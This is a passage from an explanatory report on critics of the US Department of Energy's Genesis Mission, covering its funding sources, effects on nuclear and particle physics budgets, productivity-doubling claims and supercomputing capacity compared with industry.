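# Criticisms of the US Department of Energy's Frontier AI Ambitions

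## What the Department of Energy has promised to do with AI

The US Department of Energy (DOE) is responsible for energy research, much of the government's basic science, and building and maintaining the country's nuclear weapons. Since November 2025 it has also led the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within ten years using artificial intelligence (AI). Critics argue that DOE has promised more than Congress has funded, takes money from other science, trails industry in computing power and staff, relies on companies it does not control, and adds to energy costs. DOE has committed to less than some of its rhetoric suggests, but still to a great deal.

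### A department with supercomputers

DOE does much of its research through 17 national laboratories, most of them run by contractors. Its Office of Science funds basic research in fields such as fusion, particle physics, materials and biology. It also funds large facilities, such as accelerators and supercomputers, that outside scientists can apply to use. According to the biography printed with *Under Secretary Gil's Letter to the Community* (2025), the office of Darío Gil, DOE's Under Secretary for Science, is the largest federal sponsor of basic research in the physical sciences. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within DOE, is responsible for nuclear weapons and the laboratories that design them, including Lawrence Livermore in California.

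The department's supercomputers grew out of its nuclear weapons work. The explosion inside a warhead lasts a tiny fraction of a second and is very hard to observe, so weapon designers were among the earliest heavy users of electronic computers. They came to depend on them more after 1992, when the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing and the laboratories had to judge the condition of ageing warheads largely by simulation. The link is still visible in the job title of Rob Neely, Livermore's associate director for Weapons Simulation and Computing, who talks about Genesis in LLNL's *Big Ideas Lab explores how the Genesis Mission aims to accelerate scientific discovery*.

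Civilian scientists also needed to simulate things that are hard to examine directly, such as stars and fusion plasmas, and the Office of Science bought machines for them too. Frontier at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Aurora at Argonne near Chicago and Perlmutter at Berkeley were all running before Genesis began. In slides from March 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) listed their successors on a timeline that runs to 2033, along with three machines it is building with companies: Lux with the chipmaker AMD, and Equinox and Solstice with Nvidia and Oracle.

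### What "frontier AI" could mean here

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. DOE used the term in an earlier initiative, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), which it proposed in 2024. But a frontier ambition can mean several things. DOE could train general models that rival those of AI companies. It could build specialised scientific models and a shared research platform for scientists. Or it could use the companies' frontier models, or test them for dangers, without building its own. These ambitions face different problems. A chip shortage that would prevent DOE from out-training the companies might barely affect a group that models nuclear waste. Dependence on a supplier is mainly a concern for those who use the supplier's model.

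The two documents that launched Genesis do not promise a general model to rival AI companies' models, though some of their language could lead a reader to expect one. In the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the executive order that created the programme, President Trump placed it in a "race for global technology dominance" and compared its urgency with that of the Manhattan Project, but he told DOE to train scientific models. Gil came closest to promising a general model four days later, in his letter to DOE and laboratory staff. He wrote that the mission's data would train "the next generation of AI systems" and push them beyond language and code into science and engineering, but he did not say whose systems he meant.

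Gil also gave good reasons for not trying to outbuild the industry. He wrote that DOE used to be impressed by supercomputers that cost billions, but companies were now building AI machines for tens of billions each and planned to spend more than $2 trillion on US computing and data centres over five years. He proposed partnership instead, calling it "our only path to success".

One early award sounds more ambitious because it is for "self-improving" models, a term people usually attach to frontier research. Zhang (2025) reported for the American Institute of Physics, in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, that DOE gave Argonne $30 million in December 2025 for a Transformational AI Models Consortium, which is to build such models for several scientific and engineering fields. These models are for science, though, and $30 million is small beside the sums Gil had just quoted.

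DOE's plainest promises, made from the first day, are specialised models and a shared platform. The order directs DOE to train "scientific foundation models". A foundation model is a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks; in a scientific version the data might be reactor measurements or genomes instead of web text. DOE's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* gives examples. For nuclear cleanup, DOE wants a model that learns from more than 30 years of operating data from its waste-processing plants and predicts how laboratory-proven processes will behave at full scale. For fusion, it wants "digital twins", simulations that mirror a real machine closely enough for engineers to try out designs and controls on them. In the microelectronics entry, however, DOE calls for "Frontier AI" without specifying who would build it.

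DOE has also said since November 2025 that it would use companies' computing and AI models. Trump gave the Secretary of Energy 90 days to identify computing available through industry partners, and told him to draw up standard agreements for sharing data and models with them. By July 2026 DOE had told the winners of its first competition, in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), that they would get advanced AI models and software from industry partners as well as time on its own supercomputers. The order contains no instruction to examine companies' models for dangers. A week after the launch, NNSA requested information on "transformational AI capabilities for national security", but such a request does not commit the agency to act.

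### The Genesis Mission

Trump signed the order on 24 November 2025. He made Energy Secretary Chris Wright responsible for carrying it out within DOE, and put his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, in charge of leading the mission overall and coordinating other agencies. Gil became the mission's director.

At the centre of the design is the American Science and Security Platform. It is a network of existing and new resources, and the order has six ingredients for it:

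- supercomputers and secure cloud computing;
- software for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision;
- tools for prediction, simulation and design;
- foundation models for particular scientific fields;
- access to federal, open and proprietary data;
- equipment for automated experiments and manufacturing.

The pieces are supposed to work as a loop. For example, a model might propose an alloy, an agent might test it in simulation, and a robotic laboratory might make and measure it. The measurements would then go back into the data, and the model would propose something better. According to Zhang, Gil told the House Science Committee in December 2025 that DOE had already built some workflows in which supercomputers conduct experiments and iterate on the results on their own. The awards that month included $40 million across four laboratories for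 an American Science Cloud, which will host models and data for outside researchers.

The deadlines were short. DOE had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 120 days to identify its first datasets and models, and 240 days to review its robotic laboratories. Within 270 days, by 21 August 2026, it had to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge, if it had the appropriations. That wording is soft enough that an agency could comply and still have little to show. Gil went further in an interview with FedScoop, saying DOE would show "quite a lot of results this year". The plan was to unveil a minimum viable product, the simplest version that people can use.

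The Department of Energy (DOE) published 26 challenges on 12 February 2026, in *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026). Judging by their titles, ten deal with nuclear energy, waste, research or weapons. The rest range from critical minerals and the power grid to particle accelerators. Some entries contain targets that an outsider could check later. In nuclear power, for example, DOE wants schedules at least twice as fast and operating costs more than 50% lower. Others do not, such as the entry on buildings, which offers shorter construction times and lower costs but gives no figure for either.

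In March, DOE invited research teams to apply for $293 million in funding (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*, 2026). It received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. On 22 July, it selected 278 projects, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. DOE cautioned that selection opens a negotiation and that it could still withdraw before it pays anything.

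The Department of Energy announced a second round of awards on 8 October in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The round added six first-phase projects and twelve "Phase II" awards, which go to teams with work already under way and average about $13 million. This brought the total to 297 projects, by DOE's count. The Phase II list is a fair sample of what Genesis pays for. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, will build a digital twin of its SPARC fusion device. The University of California San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold so that models can train on it. Fermilab, DOE's particle physics laboratory, will use AI to design chips that survive radiation and extreme cold. None of these teams is trying to build a general-purpose model.

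The programme has spread beyond DOE. NASA joined in July (Taveau, 2026, *NASA Joins Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI-Driven Discovery*). By the first anniversary, 20 federal agencies were taking part and the list of challenges had grown from 26 to 33, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026).

In his letter, Gil set the goal of doubling the "productivity and impact" of the country's science and engineering in ten years, and in half that time at the national laboratories, or by about the end of 2030. This goal is DOE's own; in his order, Trump spoke only of multiplying the return on public research spending. By March 2026, in Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026), Gil was speaking of the productivity and impact of research spending, which is harder to double than total output because a country can raise its output simply by spending more. He also gave some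 more tangible targets with dates: quantum computers that are no longer prone to error by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within ten years.

### "Super Intelligence"

DOE's recent documents use the phrase "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI". The change comes from a speech that Trump gave at the United Nations on 22 September 2026. He said that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake" and that all US government documents would use "super" from then on. Walker (2026) pointed out in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* that "superintelligence" already meant intelligence that surpasses human abilities, and that it was unclear whether Trump meant to invoke that meaning.

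DOE's usage suggests that "SI" is only a new label for AI. Four days before the speech, *The Genesis Mission* (2025), the department's main web page on the programme, still used "AI" throughout its description. In the October awards, DOE wrote "SI" in its own prose, while several project titles, which the applicants had presumably chosen months earlier, kept "AI". The anniversary fact sheet says Trump founded Genesis in 2025 to harness Super Intelligence, although the text he signed uses "artificial intelligence". So when DOE reports that it has deployed its "first SI supercomputer", it means a supercomputer for AI and is not claiming to have built a machine that outthinks people.

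### Requests, authorizations, appropriations and gifts in kind

Much of the argument over Genesis depends on budget terms that sound alike. Suppose DOE wants to run an AI laboratory called Juniper at $100 million a year. The president includes $100 million for Juniper in his annual budget proposal. This is a request, and it is not binding. Congress then passes a law that establishes Juniper and allows up to $80 million a year for it. This is an authorization, which gives Juniper a legal basis and a funding ceiling but usually no money. Later Congress passes a spending law with $30 million for Juniper. This is an appropriation, which DOE needs before it can hire anyone. Finally, a chip company offers Juniper computing time that it values at $50 million. This is an in-kind contribution. It may be very useful, but DOE cannot use it to pay a salary or repair a roof, and the $50 million is the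 company's price for its own product.

Juniper could accurately be called a $100 million proposal or an $80 million programme or partnership by a supporter, and a $30 million one by a critic.

An executive order cannot appropriate money, and Trump's order on Genesis makes its tasks subject to appropriations in seven places. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil said that for the programme to last, Congress needed to provide more money for research, which would take an appropriation, and pass a bipartisan law codifying the mission, which would be an authorization. The largest figure in DOE's anniversary fact sheet, $2.5 billion from the companies and other partners in the Genesis consortium, represents AI tools and computing resources, similar to Juniper's computing time.

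### The critics, and who answers them

Genesis has several kinds of critics, and some of them like the idea. Deborah Ross of North Carolina, the senior Democrat on the House energy subcommittee, told the December 2025 hearing that she was enthusiastic about the mission but objected that the administration was cutting the science it depends on. Physicists and other researchers who rely on Office of Science grants fear that Genesis is taking money from their own fields. The former officials among the critics know how DOE's budgets and laboratories work. Policy institutes tend to focus on safeguards. LawAI, for example, treated the order as a chance to modernise the oversight of dual-use research, which can help attackers as well as doctors. Residents near data centres worry about their electricity and their surroundings, and many of them may have no view on AI in science.

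For DOE, Wright makes the big announcements, but Gil usually testifies and gives the interviews. Gil came to government after 22 years at IBM, where his last job was director of research, and he had chaired the National Science Board, which governs the National Science Foundation. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reported that in November 2026 he disputed accounts that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis.

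## Whether the money exists and where it comes from

The complaint that DOE announces AI programmes without money from Congress fits FASST, its 2024 proposal, very well. It fits Genesis less well, because DOE has been awarding money under that name since December 2025. The argument over Genesis is mostly about what that money would otherwise have paid for.

### FASST

DOE published the details of FASST on 16 July 2024, as Dabbs (2024) reported in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research*. DOE promised to "build the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems". It argued that parts of the government's AI capability lagged behind industry while foreign adversaries were investing heavily, and that the country could lose its scientific edge without FASST. The plan depended on Congress funding it in an election year.

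Senators Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska had a bill to authorize $2.4 billion a year for FASST over five years, or $12 billion in all. The bill would not itself have provided the money, and it lapsed without passing when that Congress ended in January 2025. Manchin left the Senate at the same time. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, says FASST "never got beyond the planning stage".

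DOE did nothing improper by proposing FASST, because an agency has to describe a programme before Congress can decide whether to fund it. But a reader of the announcement could easily have thought that DOE was about to build something.

### What has paid for Genesis so far

Trump's order committed no money to Genesis, yet DOE announced $320 million in awards about two weeks later. DOE could move that fast because much of the work was already under way. Zhang noted that it had opened some of the funding competitions in 2024, before Genesis existed. Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, also credited the July 2025 tax and spending law. That law gave DOE $150 million towards self-improving AI models for science, mainly to clean and prepare data, and gave NNSA another $115 million to speed up its work with AI.

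So Congress had paid for some AI for science, though not for a programme called Genesis. The $150 million would cover less than half of the December awards even if DOE had spent all of it on them. According to IFP, most of the money for those awards and the $293 million competition that followed came from DOE's regular annual appropriations. Some came from funds that the laboratories set aside for research of their own choosing. Sharon Stephenson, who directs physics research in DOE's merged physics office, similarly told accelerator users in May 2026 that DOE would pay for the competition with "prior and current fiscal year funds" (Stephenson, 2026, *DOE Office of High Energy & Nuclear Physics Report*).

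The two rounds total about $614 million. Even if DOE had put all of the 2025 law's $265 million into them, including NNSA's share, it would still have had to find about $349 million in its ordinary budget.

Trump signed the 2026 energy and science appropriations on 23 January (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026), but the nuclear physicists who later complained to Congress found no dedicated Genesis money in them. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that in April Gil praised Congress's "fantastic support" while asking for more, especially for AI supercomputers.

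The researchers DOE selected for these awards can expect to be paid, so the criticism that it announced a programme without funds is wrong in their case. The better criticism is that DOE, not Congress, decided how much of its existing budget should go to Genesis.

### The $5 billion pledge

The largest federal figure, more than $5 billion, is also the vaguest. Kratsios announced it on 22 July as "Federal commitments" from more than 15 agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The total includes research awards and funding opportunities, but also datasets and research facilities, many of which taxpayers have already paid for. The White House did not break the total down by agency or separate new money from old.

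Publicly disclosed planned contributions add up to roughly a third of the $5 billion. The Defense Department was "on track" to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget, according to the American Institute of Physics. NASA's administrator estimated its contribution at over $100 million over the next few years. Most of this money would come from the 2027 budget, and that fiscal year had not begun.

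Kratsios's own testimony suggests that little or none of the pledge is new money, though nobody can give a figure without the missing breakdown. He told the House Science Committee the same day that the money would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, and that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027, as Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. If the agencies' total research budget shrinks, a larger share for AI leaves less for everything else. When members asked about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, he said he did not know the details.

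### The 2027 budget

Trump's 2027 budget included no direct request for Genesis, but it did include $1.2 billion for a new DOE Office of AI and Quantum, which would coordinate the mission. According to *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026), the money was for operating the Lux, Equinox and Solstice supercomputers, upgrading the laboratories that house them, and quantum computing. Congress had already appropriated this money in the 2021 infrastructure law for "hydrogen hubs", regional networks of hydrogen producers and users, and DOE wanted permission to spend it on AI instead.

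Both chambers rejected the idea, though neither was hostile to the mission, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The House bill would increase AI and quantum research at the Office of Science in support of Genesis and provide $60 million for Equinox and Lux, according to AIP's *The Week of May 18, 2026* (2026). AIP also reported that the House committee asked DOE for a briefing on how much support Genesis should expect in future. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft on 12 November. According to Wilkinson, the draft would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three DOE offices.

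That is 39% of what DOE requested for the AI and quantum office, although the two sums would not pay for exactly the same things. Here are the main figures beside the yearly amount in the FASST bill:

| Sum | Where the money would come from | Status | Share of FASST's $2.4 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $320 million, December 2025 awards | Mostly regular DOE appropriations, partly the 2025 tax and spending law | Awarded | 13% |
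| $293 million, 2026 competition | DOE funds from 2026 and earlier years | Projects selected | 12% |
| $1.2 billion, AI and quantum office | Hydrogen hub money | Both chambers rejected it | 50% |
| $60 million, two supercomputers | 2027 House bill | Not law | 2.5% |
| $467.8 million, Genesis ceiling | 2027 Senate draft | Not law | 19% |

The $5 billion pledge does not belong in the last column, because it covers several years and many agencies.

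The ceiling would let DOE spend up to $467.8 million on Genesis but would not provide the money, which would presumably come from the three offices' own budgets. If those budgets did not grow by the same amount, other work would have to shrink.

Congress had still not passed a 2027 appropriation for Genesis when Wilkinson's article appeared on 23 November. DOE and the laboratories were running at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Under another stopgap, DOE would probably keep paying for Genesis from budgets that Congress wrote for other purposes.

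### The squeeze on nuclear and particle physics

Physicists expected trouble as early as December 2025, when *Science* published *DOE boost for AI, fusion could squeeze basic research* (Cho, 2025). The article covered a reorganisation that could change the mission of the Office of Science.

By the spring, nuclear physicists thought it had happened. Researchers had learned that DOE expected to cut most of their research budgets by a third, even though Congress had just given its nuclear physics programme $866 million for 2026, 5% more than the year before and the most in the programme's history. The leaders of the field's professional body, the Division of Nuclear Physics, told Congress about the expected cuts in a letter, *Support for research in nuclear physics*, which they opened for signatures on 31 March. They warned that the cuts would end funding for more than a third of university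 research groups.

A programme's budget can grow while its researchers lose money because grants are only a small part of it. Stephenson estimated that in 2026 about $481 million would go to operating accelerators and other facilities, $175 million to construction and equipment, and $210 million to research. DOE is building the Electron-Ion Collider at an estimated cost of $1.7 billion to $2.8 billion. According to the letter, researchers may have lost money because Congress had asked DOE to give priority to facility operations and had provided no dedicated money for Genesis.

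Granted AI's *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research*, an article from a company that sells services to grant applicants, says that research funding fell by 18%, DOE set aside another 10% for Genesis, and grants due for renewal ended up about a third short. Together, the two cuts amount to a loss of about 26% if the 10% comes out of the reduced budget, or 28% if it comes out of the original one, both less than a third. The gap could come from grants that DOE has promised to fund for several years. If it honours those in full, the grants up for renewal must absorb more than their share of the cuts.

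Based on the same figures, Genesis seems to have caused roughly a third of the squeeze on research, and facilities and construction caused the rest. If research funding fell 18% to $210 million, it was about $256 million in 2025, a drop of about $46 million. The programme as a whole gained about $41 million, so facilities and construction must have gained about $87 million. Genesis would take a tenth of the remaining research money, or $21 million.

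I would not rely much on this estimate, because the 18% and the 10% come from Granted AI, and the DOE presentations of March and May give no figure for a Genesis share. The cut of a third is better supported, because the field's leaders reported it to Congress.

The evidence for particle physics is weaker. Its $1.235 billion budget for 2026 is split almost evenly between research, facilities and projects, with $430.6 million for research, according to Rameika and Mantica (2026), in *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP) 101*. Particle physics could therefore absorb a cut more easily than nuclear physics. Moving $40 million out of research would take 9% of particle physicists' research money, compared with 19% for nuclear physicists. But Rameika and Mantica, who both managed these programmes for DOE, acknowledged that budgets had fallen short of what the two fields' long-term plans assumed.

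In the same month, DOE announced that it would merge the two programmes into one office. McKenzie (2026) reported in *DOE Reorganizes Office of Science* that they had been separate offices since the early 2000s and had made separate budget requests since the late 1970s. A DOE spokesperson said the wider reorganisation would leave the Office of Science "best positioned to meet its goals", and officials spoke of "synergies" between the fields. The argument is reasonable, since both fields use accelerators to study matter at very small scales. But McKenzie found it unclear who would manage the joint budget, which matters because outsiders could see the squeeze on nuclear physics only through its separate budget line. DOE still listed the two fields separately in its 2027 request.

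### The cuts that Trump proposed

That request would make things considerably worse by cutting the Office of Science to $7.14 billion. Zhang described this as a 13% cut, which matches the drop from the 2025 budget of $8.24 billion. The cut is 15% from the roughly $8.4 billion for 2026.

Biological and environmental research would lose 54%, and DOE would close a facility that measures how the atmosphere absorbs and reflects radiation. Basic energy sciences, which include materials and chemistry, would lose 20%, and nuclear and particle physics would lose 9% each. But research funding within nuclear physics would fall by $62.1 million, or about 30%, according to Stephenson, because DOE would keep its facilities at about 90% of full operation and spend $200 million on the new collider.

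Even within computing research, DOE proposed to cut mathematics and computer science while spending more on supercomputers, quantum information and AI. It explained that "consolidation of several core research efforts" would make room for the increase. This is the closest DOE comes to saying that it would fund AI by trimming other research, although the research it would trim here is also about computing.

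Asad Ramzanali, who was chief of staff at the White House science office under President Biden, told Liu that $300 million for the Genesis challenges was "a good thing to do", but he worried about it alongside a proposed 55% cut to NSF, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. NSF spent decades funding research that led to modern AI. The next advances may come from biologists, mathematicians or cognitive scientists whom DOE would not normally support, so a DOE programme cannot replace NSF's funding.

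At the December 2025 hearing, Deborah Ross objected to cuts at DOE itself, citing billions of dollars in terminated grants and a proposed 7% cut to the Office of Science for 2026. The proposed cut was actually 13.93%, according to DOE's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*. Such cuts could hurt Genesis too, because AI models for science need measurements to learn from and scientists who can tell when the output is wrong.

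Both are right about the proposals, but Congress has not adopted most of them. It increased the Office of Science's budget for 2026, and the House bill for 2027 would add another 1%. NSF is at greater risk of a cut. The House bill would give it $7 billion, far above Trump's request but $1.75 billion below the previous year, according to AIP's *The Week of May 4, 2026* (2026).

An appropriation does not guarantee that grants go out, either. By mid-April 2026, NSF had made only 613 awards that fiscal year, about a fifth of the usual number by that date, according to the monitoring group Grant Witness's calculations for APS News' *NSF lags in grant awards and Trump again proposes deep cuts* (2026).

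### Gil's two answers

Gil denies that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, but he told Wilkinson that the mission is "limited by funding". The companies' $2.5 billion does not solve this, because it comes as computing time, which DOE cannot use to renew a physicist's grant.

The two answers are consistent on their face, because a programme can be short of money without taking any from other programmes. But a shortage gives DOE a motive to look for money in its existing budget, where it found at least $349 million.

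Whether that counts as diversion depends on what DOE would otherwise have done with the money. Some of it was going to AI projects anyway, such as those from the 2024 competitions, and nobody loses a grant when DOE renames them. Other money may have stayed within a field but changed purpose. For example, nuclear physicists can apply to Genesis, and two of its challenges concern particle physics and accelerators. DOE could therefore still be supporting physics while taking grants away from theorists who have no use for AI.

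Gil's blanket denial is hard to accept because DOE has asked its science advisory committee how to "prioritize" Office of Science resources to speed up the use of AI, which means favouring AI over something else. I think his denial is most plausible for nuclear physics in 2026, where facilities and construction seem to have taken more from researchers than Genesis did. It is much less plausible as a description of DOE's plans for the future.

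DOE could settle most of this dispute by publishing the source account and funding year for each Genesis award, along with a breakdown by field for 2025 and 2026. The breakdown would list ordinary research grants separately from Genesis awards and show how many renewals DOE funded and refused. If ordinary nuclear physics grants fell only by as much as facilities and construction gained, Gil would be right about that field. If they fell further and the difference went to Genesis awards, the physicists would be right. The briefing that the House requested concerns future support for Genesis, so it may not cover 2026.

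## Whether the labs have the computing power, staff and electricity to double research output

Even with all the funding it requests, DOE could fail to double the productivity and impact of American research by about 2035. It also needs a way to measure the doubling, AI that speeds up whatever step is holding research back, enough computers and skilled people at the laboratories to use that AI, and electricity at a price the public will accept. Critics have found problems of varying seriousness with each of these.

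### What would count as doubling

Productivity is output divided by input. A laboratory that spends $100 million a year and makes ten discoveries would double its productivity by making 20 comparable discoveries for the same money, or ten for half of it. Doubling in ten years takes growth of about 7.2% a year. Gil wants the national laboratories to double their productivity in five years, which takes about 14.9% a year.

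Nobody can check these rates without knowing how DOE measures output and what baseline it uses, and its main Genesis web page gives neither. DOE counts 297 projects in Genesis's first year, but that figure measures work started rather than discoveries made. Frontier models tailored to science are also tools rather than discoveries, yet Gil gave them priority when he spoke about measurable outcomes at an Amazon event, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade*.

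Whether DOE meets its goal could depend on how it measures productivity. If it counted papers, AI could help scientists write twice as many without making more discoveries. Output per dollar can also rise because spending falls. If a laboratory's budget fell 13% and its output fell 5%, its productivity would rise 9%.

Gil applies the goal of doubling research output to what he calls America's "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine". The Office of Science spends about $8.4 billion of that, or less than 1%. If it doubled the output of every dollar and nothing else changed, national research output would rise by about 0.8%. The goal therefore depends mostly on companies and universities, many of which would use AI with or without Genesis.

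DOE can reasonably answer that a small public investment sometimes changes a whole field. IFP points out that Brookhaven, a DOE laboratory, began the collection of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank, which Google DeepMind later used to train AlphaFold. But DOE would still need a comparison, perhaps between similar fields with and without Genesis projects, to show how much it had contributed.

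Some of the individual challenges are much easier to check. DOE wants decisions about the power grid to be 20 to 100 times faster, with electricity cost and reliability at least 10% better. It also wants to halve the time that staff at its nuclear facilities spend on planning and documentation. IFP wants DOE to choose fewer challenges and set numerical targets like these for each. IFP also noticed that the 2026 competition listed 21 priority areas that only partly matched the 26 challenges, which will make it harder to trace a result back to a promise.

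### The step that holds research back

Suppose scientists spend 50 days of a 100-day project reading, coding and analysing, and the other 50 making and measuring samples. If AI cut the desk work to nothing, the project would still take 50 days, so AI could at most double its speed without also speeding up the laboratory work. If desk work took only 30 of the 100 days, the limit would be 1.43 times the original speed.

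Under Amdahl's law, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). In February 2026 Gil spoke of a future in which research goes a hundred times faster, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). AI would have to speed up at least 99% of the work to achieve that, however large *s* was. Doubling is much more plausible, since AI would have to greatly speed up only a little over half of the work.

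If AI saves a scientist seven hours of a 40-hour week and she spends them on equally productive research, her output rises by about 21%, equal to nearly three years of growth at DOE's national rate. Early figures from OpenAI suggest the savings can be larger where the experiments are themselves software. According to *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every human working day. The organisation also reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter.

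But a scientist who works with physical samples may not be able to use the time that way. If she cannot test ideas any faster, she may only accumulate more untested ones. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

Some fields can test ideas much faster than others. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical subjects will gain first, because software can easily check a mathematical proof. Some Genesis challenges have a similar advantage. For example, staff can compare a digitised nuclear record with the paper original in minutes. But a new reactor material may need years of exposure to radiation before engineers trust it, and extra computation by a language model cannot shorten that time.

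Even quick tests use resources. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* argues that once ideas are plentiful, scientists have to choose which deserve the next simulation or laboratory slot. DOE's robotic laboratories and digital twins are supposed to ease that shortage, so its plan does address the right bottleneck. But private companies such as Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs are also building robotic laboratories, and IFP advises DOE to build them only where it can add something.

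Gil accepts part of this criticism. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he told staff at Brookhaven that some problems lack suitable data or need better AI methods than now exist. He looks for problems with "good data scaling laws", where a model keeps improving as it gets bigger and learns from more data. Brookhaven scientists showed him an example, a model for nuclear and particle physics that draws on 300 petabytes of data from the laboratory's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. The collider finished its last run at about the time of his visit. The model can keep learning from the old collisions, but if it suggests an experiment that needs new ones, physicists may have to wait for the Electron-Ion Collider.

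DOE also risks spreading its effort across too many projects. IFP notes that Janelia, a non-profit research campus with a budget of about $100 million a year, is shifting entirely to using AI to understand the brain of one tiny fish. If DOE's $293 million competition paid for all 297 projects, the average would be about $1 million each, although the larger teams get far more. A million dollars might pay for a useful tool, but it is unlikely to pay for a new way of doing a whole field of science.

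AI can probably speed up much of DOE's research, and in some fields it may more than double the pace. Doubling the average pace also requires faster experiments. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) accepts the direction of the AI companies' predictions but is "cautiously ambivalent" about their size, which seems about right.

### Computing power

DOE's supercomputers look stronger in the usual rankings than they are for AI. The Top500 list ranks machines by how fast they solve equations with 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. Simulations of warheads or the climate need that precision because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Neural networks need much less precision, so developers often train them with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, which modern AI chips process far faster than 64-bit ones.

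The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility gives the peak speed of its Lux supercomputer as 317 petaflops (317 quadrillion operations a second) at 64 bits and 20 exaflops at 8 bits, 63 times as much. Lux ranked only 14th on the Top500 list in November 2026. Frontier, an older Oak Ridge machine, passed one exaflop at 64 bits in 2022, more than four times Lux's score on that list. But Frontier's chips do not support the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic that Lux offers for training, so a scientist training a large model might well prefer Lux.

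Department of Energy (2025) planned to deploy Lux in early 2026. On 20 November Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, reported that it was live and called it the first Genesis supercomputer. Most of the other new machines are still to come:

| Machine | Laboratory | Main company partners | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD | Running |
| Doudna | Berkeley | Dell, Nvidia | Due by the end of 2026 |
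| Equinox | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | Announced in 2025 |
| Solstice | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | Announced in 2025 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE | Expected in 2028 |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia, HPE | Plans unveiled |

The date for Doudna comes from Axios, the date for Discovery from TechInformed, and the Los Alamos plans from NNSA (2026).

Genesis gets half of the computing time on Lux, and AMD and paying customers get the rest. The machine has more than 4,000 AI chips and offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, where a node is a server with eight chips. Genesis's half is equal to about 1,600 chips running continuously. Shared equally among 297 projects, that would give each five or six chips, though the teams can also use DOE's older machines and computing from companies.

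Electrical power is a crude way to compare these machines with industry's, because it rises roughly with the number of chips. Frontier, Aurora and NNSA's El Capitan together drew about 93 megawatts in their Top500 tests, and Lux brings the total to roughly 100. A commercial data centre planned for Saline Township in Michigan would have 1.4 gigawatts, according to Planet Detroit (2026), or about 14 times as much. If its operators fill it with AI chips, its advantage in AI would be even larger, because much of DOE's hardware is older or belongs to the weapons programme.

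Solstice would narrow the gap between DOE and the companies. DOE and Nvidia plan to give it 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, ten times as many as Equinox, and it would probably draw 150 to 200 megawatts. That would still be at most a seventh as much power as the Saline Township site, and the companies are continuing to expand.

DOE's claim that it need not match industry is convincing for the specialised models it is mostly building, because their developers may run short of good data long before they run short of chips. Still, the laboratories need more than they have. According to Zhang, Gil himself described the gap between what they and the universities could use and what DOE can offer as "massive".

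His answer is to borrow from companies. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that companies had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits by October. If a tenth of that were chip time at $3 an hour, it would buy 80 million chip-hours, nearly six years of Genesis's share of Lux. The pledges could therefore matter more to most projects than anything DOE owns, but they would also increase dependence on the companies.

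### Staff

DOE's civil servants choose projects, manage awards and negotiate with companies. Most of the scientists who build the models work for the contractors that run the laboratories. A shortage of either could slow Genesis, but in different ways.

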